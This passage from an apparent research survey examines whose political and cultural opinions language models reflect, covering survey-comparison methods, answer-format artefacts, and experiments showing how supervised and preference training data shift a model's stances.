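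The deployed chat versions were also more consistent. The researchers scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The average variance was 0.60 for the chat versions, 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. A variance of 0.60 means that about 18% of answers went against the respondent's usual side, and 0.79 means about 27% did. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, so their average near the centre doesn't mean that they took a moderate position on each issue.

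### Predicting a group's answers and giving them

Many recent studies ask the model to write down the percentage of people who would choose each option, instead of using token probabilities. Some developers don't provide token probabilities, and researchers have found that they can be a poor guide to the distribution a model is able to describe. Estimating how a group would answer is a different task from answering the question, however. A model might correctly estimate that about four in ten Americans put a strong economy before a good democracy, and still choose democracy every time someone asks it the question.

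*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on both tasks, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. In the first task, each model played a person being interviewed and answered in its own words, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In the second, each tested model estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. Both tasks covered the public as a whole and six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

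| Model | Answering as individuals: base version | Answering as individuals: chat version | Estimating percentages: base version | Estimating percentages: chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

An even split over the options has a distance of 0.582, which is better than two of the three chat models did when they answered as individuals. Their answers were too alike, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to encourage variety. The chat models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their true size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. Yet the larger chat models were clearly better than their base versions at estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the estimation test, did best, with a distance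 of 0.267.

Later training can make a model better at reporting public opinion while narrowing the range of opinions it gives. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a chat model always answers as the same character, an assistant, even when that assistant is playing a Republican or a Protestant. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that later training just reduces variety in everything the model writes.

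In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude 3.5 estimated what percentage of each OpinionQA group would choose each answer. Its estimates scored 92.1 out of 100 for people over 65 and 92.5 for people under 30. Its lowest score for any education group was 88.8, for people who had not finished high school. For people over 65, text-davinci-003 had scored the equivalent of 69.8. Claude 3.5 could evidently predict older Americans' answers well, but its higher score doesn't show that its own answers were closer to theirs than text-davinci-003's were.

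The newest models still do badly when answering as individuals. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6-sol descriptions of 640 imaginary Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked it to answer as each person, choosing between two positions on each of eight policy questions. With no description, the model's answers differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 41 percentage points. Telling it to be a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding the four demographic details reduced it to 30. A full life story didn't reduce it further.

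On one question about work and family, all 640 Korean personas chose the same position, compared with 61% of real Koreans. The model was also no better than chance at predicting which groups would favour a position more. It got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons between groups and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. Jang and colleagues tested five other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, and none got the direction right in more than half of cases. The mismatch also appeared when they compared American personas with Pew's results.

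Direct prediction works much better, at least in Europe. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could predict survey results for particular groups. In 382 cases, a group's answer differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise. If a prediction equal to the national figure counts as half right, the models got the direction of the difference right in 79% to 83% of these cases, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. The surveys and questions were different from the Korean ones, which may explain part of the improvement.

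### Countries and languages since GlobalOpinionQA

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. It used 144 questions and the same score as OpinionQA, but had the models state percentages. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. For DeepSeek-R1, the best matches included the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and the worst were Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese developer but was not especially close to China, and its pattern of countries is similar to the one Durmus and colleagues found.

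A high score may still be unimpressive if a country's opinions are close to the world average. Liu and colleagues therefore compared DeepSeek-R1 with the average distribution of answers across all the countries. This average was closer than the model to the answers of most countries, including Chile. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other developed countries better.

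The most noticeable change since 2023 is in the effect of the prompt's language. Liu and colleagues found that asking in a country's own language brought answers closer to that country's in over 82% of 240 tests. For China, GPT-5's score rose from 0.835 in English to 0.860 in Chinese. But it reached 0.895 when the researchers told the model in English to answer as a Chinese person, and using Chinese as well added almost nothing. For Germany, switching to German lowered GPT-5's score slightly, from 0.883 to 0.880. Some of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from a change of method, because Durmus and colleagues relied on a model's translations and token probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations and stated percentages.

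## Whether a match with a group reveals the writers

A survey comparison shows whose answers a model's answers resemble. Using that resemblance to identify the people who wrote the demonstrations requires assuming that the model would express the same opinions elsewhere and that it learned them from those writers. Researchers have tested the first assumption many times but have hardly tested the second.

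### Answer order and even splits

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions covered sex, income, health insurance and similar matters. The researchers read the models' answers from token probabilities, as in OpinionQA, and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

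With the options in their usual order, a given model's answers were about as spread out on one question as on another. The spread of people's answers depends on the question. Americans split almost evenly between male and female, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. To find the cause, the researchers shuffled the options and checked how often each model chose the one labelled "A". All the models were substantially biased towards that letter, and small models were the most biased.

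The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many orders of the answer options. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 70% whatever "A" stands for. It appears 70% in favour when "yes" comes first and 30% in favour when "no" comes first, so its average is 50%. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. Fine-tuned models' answers varied more between questions. GPT-4 came closest to the American population, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the population's answers.

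A model that splits its answers evenly favors no option, but it will still seem to represent a group better the more evenly that group is divided. On a question with two options, if one group divides 55% to 45%, the model's representativeness score for that group is 0.95. If another group divides 80% to 20%, the score is 0.70, and it would be the same if that group divided 20% to 80%.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In OpinionQA, the answers of people over 65 are the furthest from an even split of any age group, and those of widowed people are the furthest of any marital group. That could explain why models match both groups badly, regardless of who produced the training data.

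A model that always gives the same answer can match a group by coincidence. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Chinese model that kept answering 7 on a ten-point scale of religiosity, which is close to the averages for the United States (6.7) and Slovakia (6.4) but far from China's (2.8). Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that Americans or Slovaks had shaped the model.

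These results are a serious problem for claims about base models, but less damaging to the finding that OpenAI's fine-tuned models leaned liberal. Among political groups, moderates' answers are the closest to an even split, and the base model davinci did match moderates best, with a score of 0.792. But the fine-tuned text-davinci-003 matched liberals best, at 0.721, compared with 0.705 for moderates.

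A bias toward certain answer letters doesn't explain text-davinci-003's lean either, because the lean remained when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 0.039 to 0.047, and the gap between postgraduates and people who had not finished high school from 0.032 to 0.039. The researchers used only one random order per question, so the answer to any single question could still depend on its letter, but most of this effect should cancel out over about 1,500 questions.

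### Forced choices and free answers

Multiple-choice tests also make a model take a position it might not otherwise take. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test offers four degrees of agreement but no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 instructed the models to choose an option.

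Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out and ran the test on ten models. Four of them, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one for 75.8% of the propositions. Of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and 22 gave arguments for one side.

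The researchers then put the instruction back and reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". They used the two models that gave the most valid answers, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Both stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the test's chart, but rewording moved each of them further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the propositions, and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

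Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post that clearly agreed or disagreed with the proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test and mostly disagreed in prose, and no proposition showed the reverse. This looks more like a habit of agreeing in one format and disagreeing in the other than a change of politics. It still affected the political result, because about two-thirds of the changes on economic questions were from left to right. A model's apparent ideology can therefore depend partly on which propositions the test's designers worded positively.

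Matching models to countries has similar problems. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. The average answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change of format often shifted a model's answers by more than that, so a model could seem to match a different country when the options were reversed.

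Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. When they made it choose between people from two of 11 countries, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. The neutral answers are a better guide to what a user would see in conversation, and the forced ones may be a better guide to what the model would do if a task required it to choose, so neither set is the model's "real" opinion. The researchers don't dismiss surveys of models, but they recommend that people who run them publish their methods in advance and look for conditions under which their results fail.

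### What survives a change of format

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to these objections in *IssueBench*, which used no survey questions. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations between users and chatbots, and combined them into 2.49 million prompts. For their tests, they used 1,000 of the requests with every issue and collected five answers to each prompt from eight models. Another model classified each answer as for, against or neutral, or as a refusal, and almost never labelled an answer on one side as being on the other.

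On at least 70% of the issues, each model took one stance in most of its answers, even when the prompt named the issue neutrally. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, staying neutral on 69 and taking a side on 111. Nearly everyone would want a firm stance on some of those, such as domestic violence, but most of the 212 are politically contested. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were much closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones.

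So a stance can persist across a thousand different requests. *IssueBench* measures the most common stance across those requests, while the 2024 study looked for any contradiction among ten, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The models also lean in the same direction as in OpinionQA, though the method is completely different. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument for using the Political Compass Test, citing earlier work in which models leaned in the same direction on a range of political questionnaires.

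The direction of a model's average lean is therefore fairly well established, at least for American politics. Its answer to a single question and its exact distance from a group are less reliable. Identifying a pool of writers would require those details, because many possible pools lean slightly towards the Democrats.

### The resemblance to OpenAI's contractors

Santurkar and colleagues wrote that the groups OpenAI's fine-tuned models matched best (liberal, well educated, well paid and mostly not religious) "line up with" the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. They also noted that almost none of the contractors were over 65, a group the models matched badly, and that widowed people and frequent churchgoers might be hard to recruit as crowd workers. This is roughly what one would expect if the people who write and judge answers pass on their opinions.

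The researchers added in a footnote that they could not conclude that the model reflected the contractors' opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workers behind its production models. Text-davinci-003 also came out after InstructGPT and may have had a different workforce.

Even if the workforce was the same, the contractor survey and the model can be compared only on age and education, because the survey has no figures on politics, religion or income. Text-davinci-003's opinions matched those of young people barely better than those of old people. The survey and the model clearly agree only on education, and so many people have degrees that this match does little to identify the writers.

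The absence of older contractors doesn't explain the poor match with older Americans either. The base model, davinci, had no demonstrators, yet it already matched older people worse than younger ones. Fine-tuning by a young workforce should have widened this gap, but the gap almost closed.

A bigger problem is that OpinionQA compares models only with groups of Americans, while Filipinos and Bangladeshis together made up 44% of the contractors who gave a nationality. A model that reflected Bangladeshi opinions would still have some American group as its closest match. A proper test would use surveys from Bangladesh and the Philippines, and preferably the contractors' own answers, since people who do online work in English may not share the opinions of the rest of their country.

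One detail in Santurkar and colleagues' figures hints at an influence from South Asia. When the answer options were shuffled, davinci matched American Protestants (0.799) better than Muslims (0.778) or Hindus (0.771). For text-davinci-001, which had only supervised training, the order was reversed, with Hindus at 0.682, Muslims at 0.673 and Protestants at 0.661. But American Hindus and Muslims differ from Protestants in other ways, such as age. The researchers' summary of the unshuffled results doesn't include Hindus or Muslims among the well-matched groups, so the pattern may not be reliable.

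AI21's fine-tuned model is a useful comparison, because Santurkar and colleagues found that it behaved much like a base model. It was still closest to moderates and to people with low incomes. On politics, the result depends on the order of the options:

| Options | AI21 model | Very conservative | Liberal | Gap in favour of liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | j1-grande | 0.805 | 0.786 | −0.019 |
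| Original order | j1-grande-v2-beta (fine-tuned) | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled | j1-grande | 0.796 | 0.784 | −0.012 |
| Shuffled | j1-grande-v2-beta (fine-tuned) | 0.798 | 0.776 | −0.022 |

With the options in their original order, the fine-tuned model is more liberal than j1-grande, but with the options shuffled it is slightly less liberal. OpenAI's models shift more consistently, so training on human feedback does not automatically make a model liberal. However, the researchers don't say who AI21's writers were. The contrast would support the idea that writers pass on their opinions if AI21's writers had different views from OpenAI's contractors, and would count against it if their views were similar. The researchers also warn that j1-grande itself may have had some instruction training.

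A model can agree most with a group that is unlikely to have written its demonstrations. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgements about content moderation with those of people from around the world. On three of the four datasets used to profile the models, their judgements agreed most with those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and least with those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. These women are very unlikely to have written most of the world's demonstrations. Whatever produces this match could also produce a match with American graduates.

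### Other explanations for the same lean

OpenAI's screening, instructions or preference training could have moved the model towards the opinions of educated liberals, whatever the contractors themselves thought. Web text could have done so too. A base model's opinions average out near the political centre, but the texts most similar to a polite, well-informed assistant's answers may come mainly from educated liberals. Fine-tuning the model to write in that style would then bring out their opinions as well.

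These explanations make different predictions:

| Source of the lean | What one would expect to observe | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators' own opinions | Models trained on different pools differ in the same way as the pools' own survey answers | Only a loose resemblance in education |
| Screening | An unscreened pool with the same backgrounds produces a weaker lean | OpenAI's unscreened contractors wrote no training data |
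| Labelling instructions | New instructions change the lean even if the writers stay the same | Researchers' written positions changed GPT-3's answers in the PALMS study |
| Preference training | Little lean after SFT, and much more afterwards | Between a quarter and two-thirds of OpenAI's shift was present after supervised training |
| Web text | A base model leans the same way when a prompt makes it write as an assistant | Models from different developers lean alike |
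| Test format | The lean disappears with shuffled options or free text | It survived both |

The evidence largely rules out only the last explanation, that preference training caused all of the lean. Some of the lean was there before preference training, although contractors' ratings had also influenced the supervised data.

When models from different developers share opinions, one company's contractors are hard to credit as the cause. *IssueBench* found that models from four families (Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT) had strikingly similar stances on the great majority of issues. Four separate pools of writers would be unlikely to produce that by chance. Shared web text would easily explain it, as would developers hiring similar people or training on answers from one another's models.

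Testing a model after each stage of training can show when a lean appears. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) gives the same survey questions to a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and to the three versions of Tülu 3 that developers made from it in turn, by SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Such a comparison can separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of later training, but it can't separate the influence of the demonstrators from that of their instructions, because all three Tülu 3 versions build on the same set of demonstrations.

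### The experiment that would decide it

To isolate the writers' effect, researchers would have to vary only the writers. They would give several pools of people the same prompts and instructions, then train a copy of the same base model on each pool's answers, using SFT only. They would then compare the copies' opinions using multiple-choice questions with shuffled options and questions with free-text answers.

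The experiment would need further controls. The writers should take the opinion survey themselves, so that researchers can compare each model with its actual writers instead of with a national average. Each population should supply several pools of writers, because the difference between two pools of Filipinos, for example, shows how much variation is due to chance. The pools' answers should be about equally long and well written, or the models may differ for those reasons. Repeating the experiment with a second set of instructions would show whether the writers or the instructions matter more. A version with no political prompts would test whether a model can pick up its writers' politics from their answers on other subjects, such as gardening.

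If writers pass on their opinions, a model trained on conservatives' answers should be measurably more conservative than one trained on liberals' answers to the same prompts. If the models' opinions come from instructions or web text instead, the two models should be about the same.

No published study appears to have done this with people who write demonstrations. The nearest study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), varied the people who judge answers. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five answers from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a pool of 1,761 that a model without safety training had written in response to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27%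 higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings for each. They used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality scored | Average difference | p-value |
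|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

The choice of raters had a real but small effect. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and training on the majority's verdict reduced it by 0.158, a difference of 0.084. The effects were also narrow, since models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's. This does not support the idea that a model picks up a group's whole outlook from a sample of its judgements.

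Liberals gave the answers lower marks for emotional awareness than conservatives did, and the models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher. Stricter raters apparently produced models that did better by their standard. These results may not carry over to demonstrations, because demonstrators write the text a model copies instead of rating its answers. The study also didn't measure the models' opinions. Because each person rated only five answers, the groups may not have judged quite the same material.

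*Whose Preferences?* (2024) took a similar approach with an older kind of model, training classifiers on labels from one demographic group at a time. These classifiers sort items into categories rather than write text, so they are even less like chat models.

Another study did vary the writers, though other things varied too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested OpinionGPT, a set of variants of one small model, Phi-3 Mini. OpinionGPT's developers had trained each variant on Reddit posts from a forum for a particular group, such as r/AskAGerman. Williams and colleagues asked ten variants 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times each. All ten gave answers closer to their own group's than the original model did.

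This could happen because writers pass on their opinions, but there are two other possible explanations. Each forum has its own questions as well as its own members, so the prompts varied along with the writers. The variants' answers were also more spread out than the original model's, and often more than real people's. More spread-out answers can score better without being any closer in opinion.

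A further test by Williams and colleagues suggests that the variants had not learned much about how the groups differ. In real surveys, groups that score high on one question tend to score high on certain others. The researchers calculated these relationships for every pair of questions, both among the real groups and among the variants. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the original model was just told which group to imitate, the correlation was 0.16.

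Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the training much more tightly but used no human writers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions, with every answer taken from one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. They also moved towards it when answering in their own words. In a smaller version of the experiment, the two sides were the majority answers of two demographic groups in Pew surveys.

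Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of each model towards each side, so the opinions in the training answers clearly caused the change. But they chose those opinions themselves and made every answer agree. Real writers would disagree with one another, and most of their answers would be about other subjects.

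## Experiments on how demonstration data sets a model's opinions

Developers rarely intend to give a model opinions when they collect demonstrations. Most answers in an ordinary SFT dataset cover topics like code or homework, and only a small share touch on politics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether such datasets still change a model's stances, and how early in training this happens.

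### Two ordinary datasets

The researchers fine-tuned two copies each of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They trained one copy on about 256,000 examples from the English conversations in WildChat, the collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the other on about 47,000 synthetic examples from Alpaca.

For the test, they used questions about values that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. They kept 550, with 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. If $v(T)_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$, the drift between two points in training is

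$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{after}}(T)_s - v_{\text{before}}(T)_s$$

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

On immigration, training the Llama 3 3B base model on WildChat raised its share of neutral responses by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share (+0.01) but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

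Bhatia and colleagues then searched each dataset for examples that resembled the test questions. Of these examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Each model had therefore moved towards the stances in its own training data, as one would expect from the SFT loss.

The researchers sorted 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If that sample is typical, about 45% of WildChat's examples on these topics were refusals, so the model may have learned to decline such questions more than to weigh both sides.

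A model that supported every topic on the list would sound liberal on abortion and conservative on the death penalty, so "support" isn't a political direction either. Bhatia and colleagues link Alpaca's pattern to earlier findings that synthetic datasets tend to be overly agreeable.

WildChat's answers, like Alpaca's, came from a model, which the researchers identify as GPT-3.5. The study is good evidence that demonstrations can quickly change a model's stances, but it has no human demonstrators whose backgrounds or opinions could explain the change. The datasets also differ in prompts and size, so the stances in the answers may not explain the whole difference between the models.

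### Why preference training often changed less

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned models on two popular sets of preference data, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that relies on a reward model, and two methods that train directly on pairs of answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO.

They report that this caused "minimal to no" change in stance, which slightly understates some of their results. After training on UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 with any method.

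Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. The loss for DPO makes it clear why this matters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as probable and the rejected one doesn't change, the loss falls to 0.58. If both become ten times as probable, it stays at 0.69. So when both answers favour immigration, making the model more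 favourable to it does little to lower the loss.

To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table gives the change in the preferred stance for the Llama 3 3B model they had first trained on WildChat.

| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
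|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference training can clearly change a model's opinions if the preferred and rejected answers disagree enough. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens stances the model already tends to take and moves it only part of the way towards other stances. The immigration results fit that description, but the abortion results don't, because DPO moved the model slightly further towards opposition than towards support.

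They attribute the differences between methods to the mathematics of each one. PPO, for example, penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. But they also used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two methods. The learning rate controls the size of each training step. They took these settings from earlier recommendations, so the comparison reflects common practice but can't isolate the effect of the method. PPO didn't always preserve the original stances. With a different starting model, it raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54.

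### Political content at each stage of training

*Value Drifts* leaves out the original training on web text, which could have given the models their initial opinions. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined that text and the later training data. They used Olmo, a family of models whose developers publish all the training data. A language model classified sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting non-political documents as neutral.

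In the data for Olmo 2, 4.2% of the documents sampled from the original training text leaned left and 1.5% leaned right. The SFT data contained less political content, but the imbalance was greater. Of 193,447 documents, 2,863 leaned left and 242 leaned right, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

A revised version of the study covers Olmo 3 and two other model families. Political documents made up an average of 5.4% of the original training datasets and 2.46% of the data for SFT and preference training. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in the data with the models' stances on eight policy issues, including migration and environmental protection.

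| Stage | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation between data and Olmo 3's stances |
|---|---|---|
| Original training on text | 1.66 to 2.55, across four datasets | 0.91 to 0.92, for the two datasets Olmo 3 used |
| SFT | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference training | 4.47 | 0.93 |

The classifier tended to mistake left-leaning documents for neutral ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

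The correlations are high at every stage, but they can't show which stage gave Olmo 3 its opinions. Stances on the eight issues were nearly identical across the four original training datasets (an average correlation of 0.96), and the SFT and preference data had similar leanings. A model that had learned its stances entirely from web text would therefore match the SFT data well too. With only eight issues, the apparent rise from 0.91 to 0.96 could also be due to chance. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are associations and don't show that changing the data would change the model.

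They conclude that the match between data and model already exists before SFT, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values. Both can be true if web text gives the base model a weak lean and SFT determines how often and how firmly the model expresses it. Olmo 3's base version leaned in the same direction as its later versions, but less strongly. Aldahoul and colleagues likewise found base models near the political centre and chat models well to the left of it.

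### Countries and dialects in earlier models

Some of a model's opinions barely change during SFT and preference training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from different stages of training, all built on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. One of them, Starling, was trained with a reward model that strongly favored some countries over others. On 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, the reward model's ranking of countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2023 poll (a correlation of 0.85).

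Starling itself did not learn this ranking. Its preferences stayed close to those of its base model, Mistral, as did those of the other models built on Mistral, including the ones that had only had SFT. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training can't change opinions on subjects that its prompts don't cover. The same may be true of SFT, since two different SFT datasets also left Mistral's ranking mostly unchanged.

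Survey answers did change between the base and chat models. The researchers used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2's base model was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The base model was 0.3 points closer to Americans than to Jordanians, and the chat version was 4.5 points closer. All the chat models moved towards American opinion relative to Nigeria, Jordan and China, but showed no significant change relative to Germany or Australia.

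GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements for three of the four chat models, so American raters can't have directly caused the shift in those three. They may still have influenced GPT-4.

SFT also affected how well the models understood different speakers. In one test, models read conversations from a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Mistral's base version got about 8% right for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers alike. One SFT dataset raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for Americans, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians, which opened a gap between the groups. Preference training then made much less difference.

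These are small models from 2023, and the researchers compared finished versions instead of training their own. They could not separate the two stages for Llama 2 Chat because Meta had never released the SFT-only version.

### Training on deliberately partisan answers

Researchers can test the effect of opinions more directly by writing them into the training answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, excluding questions that touched on the other five topics.

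The models moved towards the chosen side on most topics, including ones that were not in the training data. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. As few as 100 answers had a clear effect, and so did partisan answers that made up only 2% of a larger dataset. GPT-4 also labelled the results, but its labels agreed well with those of human annotators and two other models.

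The 2% figure is close to the share of political documents in Olmo 2's SFT data, and most of those documents leaned left. A small amount of incidental politics in an ordinary dataset might therefore be enough to shift a model's opinions. However, Chen and colleagues chose questions that called for an opinion and answers that consistently took one side, so their 2% probably had more influence.

Fine-tuning can also reproduce finer political differences. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three models to express positions ranging from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning worked much better than telling a model which ideology to adopt.

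Chen and colleagues warn that crowd workers could unintentionally pass on their biases in this way. That is plausible, but GPT-4 wrote all the partisan answers in their study. A few other studies have used text by people with known political views. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), a researcher fine-tuned one model on left-leaning magazines and books and another on right-leaning ones. The right-leaning model moved to the right on four political tests. The left-leaning training set, at least, also included answers that GPT-3.5 had written, and magazine articles aren't demonstrations in the usual sense.

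Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, trained a model on 100,000 comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament. The model described the parties' views more accurately than ChatGPT did. But the prompt assigned the model a party, so it learned what each party's candidates say when asked for that party's views, which is different from adopting the candidates' opinions as its default.

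In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) trained variants of a model on different groups' Reddit forums. When they asked the original version of OpinionGPT about stricter gun laws, the answer from the variant trained on liberals' answers supported a national register of guns and their owners, while the conservative variant's answer supported more guns.

The prompts named the forum during both training and use. A base model trained on a lot of Reddit text may already be able to write like people on a forum for conservatives, and the name alone could bring out some of that. Haller and colleagues also selected the answers with the most upvotes, so the variants learned the opinions most popular on each forum. The variants picked up other traits too, and the one trained on women's answers wrote about gun laws as an Australian.

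### From economics and music to politics

Demonstrations might change a model's views on political issues they don't discuss. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers about economics, musical taste and workplace advice. The economics answers came in left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Both were written in dry academic prose and contained nothing that a moderation filter would block. They then used a model to rate how far the fine-tuned models' views had moved on ten other political and social subjects.

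| Training answers | Number of examples | Average shift (positive is left) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice that stressed structural causes | 50 | +0.15 |

The workplace advice moved the model almost as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did, though the advice looked like ordinary material from a human-resources consultant. Answers about music had a similar effect when they sounded like the writing of a conservative country fan or a progressive fan of indie and hip-hop.

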